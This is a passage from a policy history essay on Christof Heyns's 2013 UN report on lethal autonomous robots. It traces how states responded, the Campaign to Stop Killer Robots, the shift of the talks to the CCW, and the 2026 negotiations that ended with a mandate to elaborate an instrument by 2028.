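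The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the update "a clarification, not a major change". The new version kept the senior review and the phrase about human judgment, and it required weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier version.

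The 2023 text may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In a letter to the Defense Secretary that month, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego (2026)). It is unclear whether the Pentagon had finished the rewrite by early December.

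On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write into statute the existing review, which Heyns had praised as a way of holding the weapons back. The draft would also require that people be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they select targets, much as Heyns had suggested in paragraph 81. But the Arms Control Association reported that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

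### What states said on 30 May 2013

Sierra Leone gave Heyns the clearest support when the Council discussed his report. Its delegate, Yvette Stevens, endorsed both the panel and the moratorium, and repeated his full list of activities the moratorium would cover. She asked who would be to blame for unlawful killings and how to keep the robots out of the wrong hands, and said such questions "need to be answered before the use of robots becomes widespread".

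Cuba's delegate said "We support [Heyns's] proposal to set up a moratorium", though much of the statement was about drones. Wareham noted that Cuba's written text did not mention the moratorium.

Pakistan's delegate said "There is a need to move beyond national moratoria" and proposed that states consider a ban on the use of LARs. Citing drones, she argued that a weapon is hard to restrict once armies are using it. Her precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states had agreed before anyone deployed such weapons. The protocol is a helpful precedent for the timing of a ban but less so for its drafting, because it prohibits lasers whose specific purpose is to blind people, whereas autonomy is a feature that weapons with many purposes can share. When the same delegate spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 56 states, she only asked Heyns whether national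 moratoria would be enough.

The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and said that it "has no plans to call for or to support an international ban". Article 36 reported that the UK had also rejected a moratorium. The transcript mentions only a ban, although the UK's reasoning would leave little need for a moratorium either.

France told the Human Rights Council that it "does not possess and does not intend to acquire robotized weapons systems" able to fire independently, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. Of the Security Council's permanent members, France came closest to what Heyns wanted. But it could change its intentions, and it did not commit to waiting for an international framework. It also questioned whether the High Commissioner needed to create a panel.

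China said the issue "should be further studied" before anyone considered what to do. Russia stressed transparency and respect for the law at every stage of development but took no position on the moratorium. Germany also favoured transparency and wanted states to include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a record of arms transfers and holdings. Brazil and Switzerland supported the panel.

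Heyns had listed no weapons or prototypes from Sierra Leone or Cuba, so Anderson and Waxman's prediction about who would join a moratorium held up at the first opportunity.

### What became of the requests

Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolutions on extrajudicial executions, said it would present the next one in 2014. It promised to renew the Special Rapporteur's mandate and to include paragraphs "on the substance of the issue". Wareham understood this to mean that the resolution would take up Heyns's recommendations, but Sweden had been discussing extrajudicial executions in general.

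The Council does not appear to have called for moratoria in 2014 or afterwards, nor does the High Commissioner's panel appear to have met. States began the international debate that Heyns requested in paragraph 121, but they held it in the CCW, starting with a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014.

No state is known to have declared the kind of moratorium Heyns described. A year after his report, Human Rights Watch and IHRC were still urging governments to adopt one. They cited the 2012 American directive as an example, calling it a "de facto moratorium". The United States had published its procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons, but the directive did not require officials to tell the public which weapons they had approved.

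Heyns had also asked robot developers to adopt codes of conduct (paragraph 122). In early 2026, one company's own limits on the use of its technology led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

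By late 2026 the United States was reorganising its forces to use more autonomy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Hegseth complained that war was changing faster than the military's purchasing process. Heyns had also feared that technology would outpace government, but he had wanted to slow the technology. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

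These plans are evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but they do not show that any army has let a machine choose and kill a person without further human involvement. Even if such a case were confirmed, governments might still disagree about whether a state had used a LAR. Tan observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a soldier marks out a village on a map and a drone picks its targets there an hour later, one government could call the soldier's choice human control, and another could call the drone a LAR.

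## How far did the report shape the campaign and the Geneva talks?

Heyns's report gave the new Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a UN document to quote and a date on which governments could be expected to respond to it. The report did not create the Campaign, which launched in London on 23 April 2013, three days before the UN posted the report, and whose members had advised Heyns while he was drafting. The report's effect on the weapons talks that began in Geneva a year later is harder to establish, because several other people were working toward the same goal.

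### Where the Campaign came from

Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 because they were worried about the weapons that the United States and others were proposing. One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, had been trying to interest the press since 2007. On the eve of the campaign's launch, he told a meeting of about 65 campaigners that the effort had mostly felt "like shouting down a wind tunnel", according to Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

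Heyns used arguments from two of the other founders, Robert Sparrow's about responsibility and Peter Asaro's about delegating the decision to kill. It is therefore much easier to show that the committee influenced Heyns than the reverse.

Jody Williams, who had helped lead the campaign to ban landmines, learned about autonomous weapons while writing an article on drones, and began asking other organisations to campaign against them. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, and Mary Wareham, who worked there, became the Campaign's coordinator. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in *Lost Causes* (2014) that whether activists take up a cause depends heavily on whether the best-connected organisations in the field adopt it. Sharkey's experience fits this theory, since the academics had published papers for years with little response until the larger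 organisations joined in. On this view, *Losing Humanity* mattered more than Heyns's report, which appeared five months later.

The Campaign did not need Heyns for its arguments either. At the London meeting, Sharkey said that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality, and that they would blur accountability and lead to "bloodless" wars and an arms race. Heyns's report covers all of these points, but the UN had not yet posted it. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told the same meeting that a human must always be "meaningfully involved" in decisions to fire. This is close to the idea of meaningful human control, which Heyns took up only later.

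### How the Campaign used the report

The Campaign reviewed the report within 24 hours of its release and published a statement welcoming it. On 30 April it sent its members a sample letter to adapt for their foreign ministers. The letter asked each government to explain its policy on fully autonomous weapons, endorse Heyns's recommendations and declare a national moratorium. Campaigners in 14 countries sent letters, and several governments replied, including Germany and the United Kingdom, according to Wareham. The letters were probably harder to ignore than ones about a pressure group's own demands, because they concerned a UN report that the ministers' diplomats in Geneva would hear presented a month later.

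The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wrote a three-page synopsis of Heyns's report, which it reissued in its *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). The synopsis is accurate but incomplete. It lists some advantages of robots, such as their freedom from panic and revenge, but omits the concessions that were least convenient for a campaign seeking a ban, including Heyns's view that some LARs might comply with the law in some situations and his several suggestions for closing the accountability gap.

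On 28 May, two days before the debate, members of the Campaign's steering committee met UN disarmament officials in Geneva, briefed about 20 journalists and held an hour-long side event, which about 60 people attended. Wareham counted 26 states at the event, although her list names only 23, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) gives 25. Sierra Leone and Cuba, the states that supported the moratorium most clearly, are not on her list, so the event probably does not explain their support.

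Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries in Geneva on 19 April, a week before the report appeared, and this briefing may have mattered more than the report. Eight of those countries later spoke about autonomous weapons in the debate, counting Argentina, which spoke for the Latin American and Caribbean states. The diplomats may have come because they were already interested, but the briefing shows that the Campaign's members had access to Geneva diplomats before they could show them Heyns's report.

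The Campaign addressed a multilateral forum for the first time in the debate on 30 May, when Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom read its statement. The statement quoted Heyns's question about whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill. The report also prompted the UN's disarmament office to comment. Its head, Angela Kane, sent a statement that set out the UN's views on these weapons publicly for the first time. She cited the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act before a weapon has fully emerged.

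The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots changed the purpose of Heyns's main recommendation, a moratorium. In *UN* (2013), a press release of 28 May, the Campaign urged states to carry out his recommendations, including the moratorium, as "a first step towards a comprehensive international ban". Heyns wanted a framework that might have allowed some of the weapons. The Campaign was open about wanting more than he did, but its version gave cautious governments a reason to refuse the moratorium, since they could expect a demand for a ban to follow. The British delegate, for instance, answered Heyns's request for moratoria by rejecting a ban.

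### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

The governments that told the Council on 30 May that it was the wrong place for the subject differed in what they wanted. The European Union argued that international humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, so the issue did not fall "squarely within the work of this council", and asked Heyns which other forums he would suggest. The UK took a similar position. The United States wanted a forum focused mainly on the law of war that included the states that had, or were considering, autonomous weapons.

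Austria, now among the governments pressing hardest for a treaty, also thought that the Council was not the right framework for an expert panel. Wanting to move the subject elsewhere therefore did not necessarily mean wanting to end the discussion. Brazil supported a panel under the Council and suggested the CCW for negotiating any future rules, "without prejudice" to the Council's own work. Pakistan, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, looked forward to more debate in the Council.

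France made the fullest case for the CCW. Its delegate said the convention would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military expertise and would involve everyone whose agreement was needed for universal rules.

France got what it wanted within six months, when the CCW's member states told their chairperson in November 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired both the meeting that made this decision and the experts' first session in May 2014. Heyns spoke at that session and again the following year, as an invited expert with no vote.

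The timing suggests that the talks began sooner because of the report. France and Brazil proposed the CCW as a forum in direct response to it, and no multilateral body had debated the subject before. In his 2014 report to the Council, which the Campaign's synopsis reproduces, Heyns praised the "commendable speed" with which UN bodies had taken up the issue and called the CCW's decision an important and serious step forward.

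The Campaign might well have reached the CCW without Heyns. Goose had worked on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states negotiated in the CCW, and he told the London meeting that the ban was a great model for prohibiting a weapon before anyone used it. Human Rights Watch already had its own report, contacts and a coalition. The most likely effect of Heyns's report was to save the Campaign perhaps a year or two by forcing governments to take a position in May 2013.

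The report may also have helped bring about the Geneva talks in a way Heyns did not intend, because a government that disliked his panel and his moratorium could offer talks in the CCW as an alternative. France seems to have done this in part, since its statement proposed the CCW and questioned the need for Heyns's panel in consecutive paragraphs.

### What the change of forum did

Moving the debate to the CCW brought in the states most likely to build the weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Rules that bind only countries without autonomous weapons would protect few people. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of these likely builders could block new rules. The Human Rights Council, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, could have called for moratoria over the objections of several large powers, though they could then have ignored the call.

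The move also narrowed the subject. Under the 2013 mandate, the experts had to work within the "objectives and purposes" of a convention on weapons in armed conflict, which left little room for the police uses that Heyns feared.

In paragraph 144 of his 2014 report, Heyns warned that states would be less likely to find a lasting solution if they treated autonomous weapons as only a disarmament issue or only a human rights issue. He asked the Council to "remain seized" of the subject and make its voice heard in the disarmament talks. This was much weaker than his 2013 request and did not mention moratoria.

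The human rights argument continued to be made, mostly outside the main talks. The Human Rights Committee took it up in General Comment 36. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new military technologies, a much broader subject than LARs. In May 2025 the General Assembly held informal consultations in New York, where states could discuss ethics and human rights as well as the law of war. Human Rights Watch published its report on autonomous weapons and human rights shortly beforehand.

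The Geneva talks continued to focus on the law of war. When the chair of the CCW's expert group summarised its conclusions in September 2026, he described a requirement of control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". He did not mention policing or the right to life. Panama complained that the conclusions omitted ethical considerations. The text that states agreed therefore reflected little of Heyns's objection in principle.

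### The talks up to November 2026

The informal meetings of experts continued in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the CCW's member states replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every member state and has met in most years since. The group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

In 2023 the member states gave the group a more definite task, asking it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a set of voluntary guidelines, and under the mandate the group was not to prejudge which it would be. This allowed states that wanted a treaty to work on the same draft as states that opposed one.

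Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote that draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. A March 2026 version described the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. This closely resembles Heyns's definition, but is poor evidence of his influence because he had borrowed that definition. During the same session the United States reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

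The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result "monumental" when he presented it to diplomats the following week, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the law of war applies, and sets out measures on human judgment, risk and accountability. It recommends that the Review Conference in November, where member states consider the whole convention, endorse these elements and decide what the group should do next.

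Other delegates were less enthusiastic. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. France listed several matters that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and when a weapon may change the limits of its own mission. The second matters because a commander who confines a weapon to one valley has very little control if the weapon can change that limit itself.

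The same discussion set out the main positions:

- **Russia** saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that existing law applied fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
- **The United States** wanted more work on how existing law applies, with smaller expert groups on particular problems and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
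- **Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama** wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations. Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China wanted a next mandate that all sides could accept.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly gives no state a veto, and it has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. It adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia,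 Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours new law. The vote is slightly less impressive than it looks because it left the form of the instrument open. During the Review Conference three weeks later, the Campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is still most of the CCW's 128 members, if all 98 belong to it, but dozens of the governments that voted for negotiations had evidently not committed to a treaty.

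### The Review Conference

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. Five of the seven states had sent diplomats to the Human Rights Watch briefing in April 2013. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol at the end.

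The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed Schialer's approach early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of the approach then gave up one part of the text after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The draft still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by half past three.

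The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but leaves open whether it will be binding. Because consensus is required, Russia or the United States could block a treaty at the end as easily as they could have blocked negotiations at the beginning. The mandate still goes further than the last one, because it sets a deadline for an instrument, whereas states were previously working only on possible elements of one.

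Opinions of the result depended on what people had hoped for. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters it showed that diplomacy could still deliver concrete results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Reuters reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

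Some observers now want states to negotiate outside the CCW. Williams and her colleagues won the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines that way, after states in the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving to another forum could deepen the divisions between states. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said discussing the weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive.
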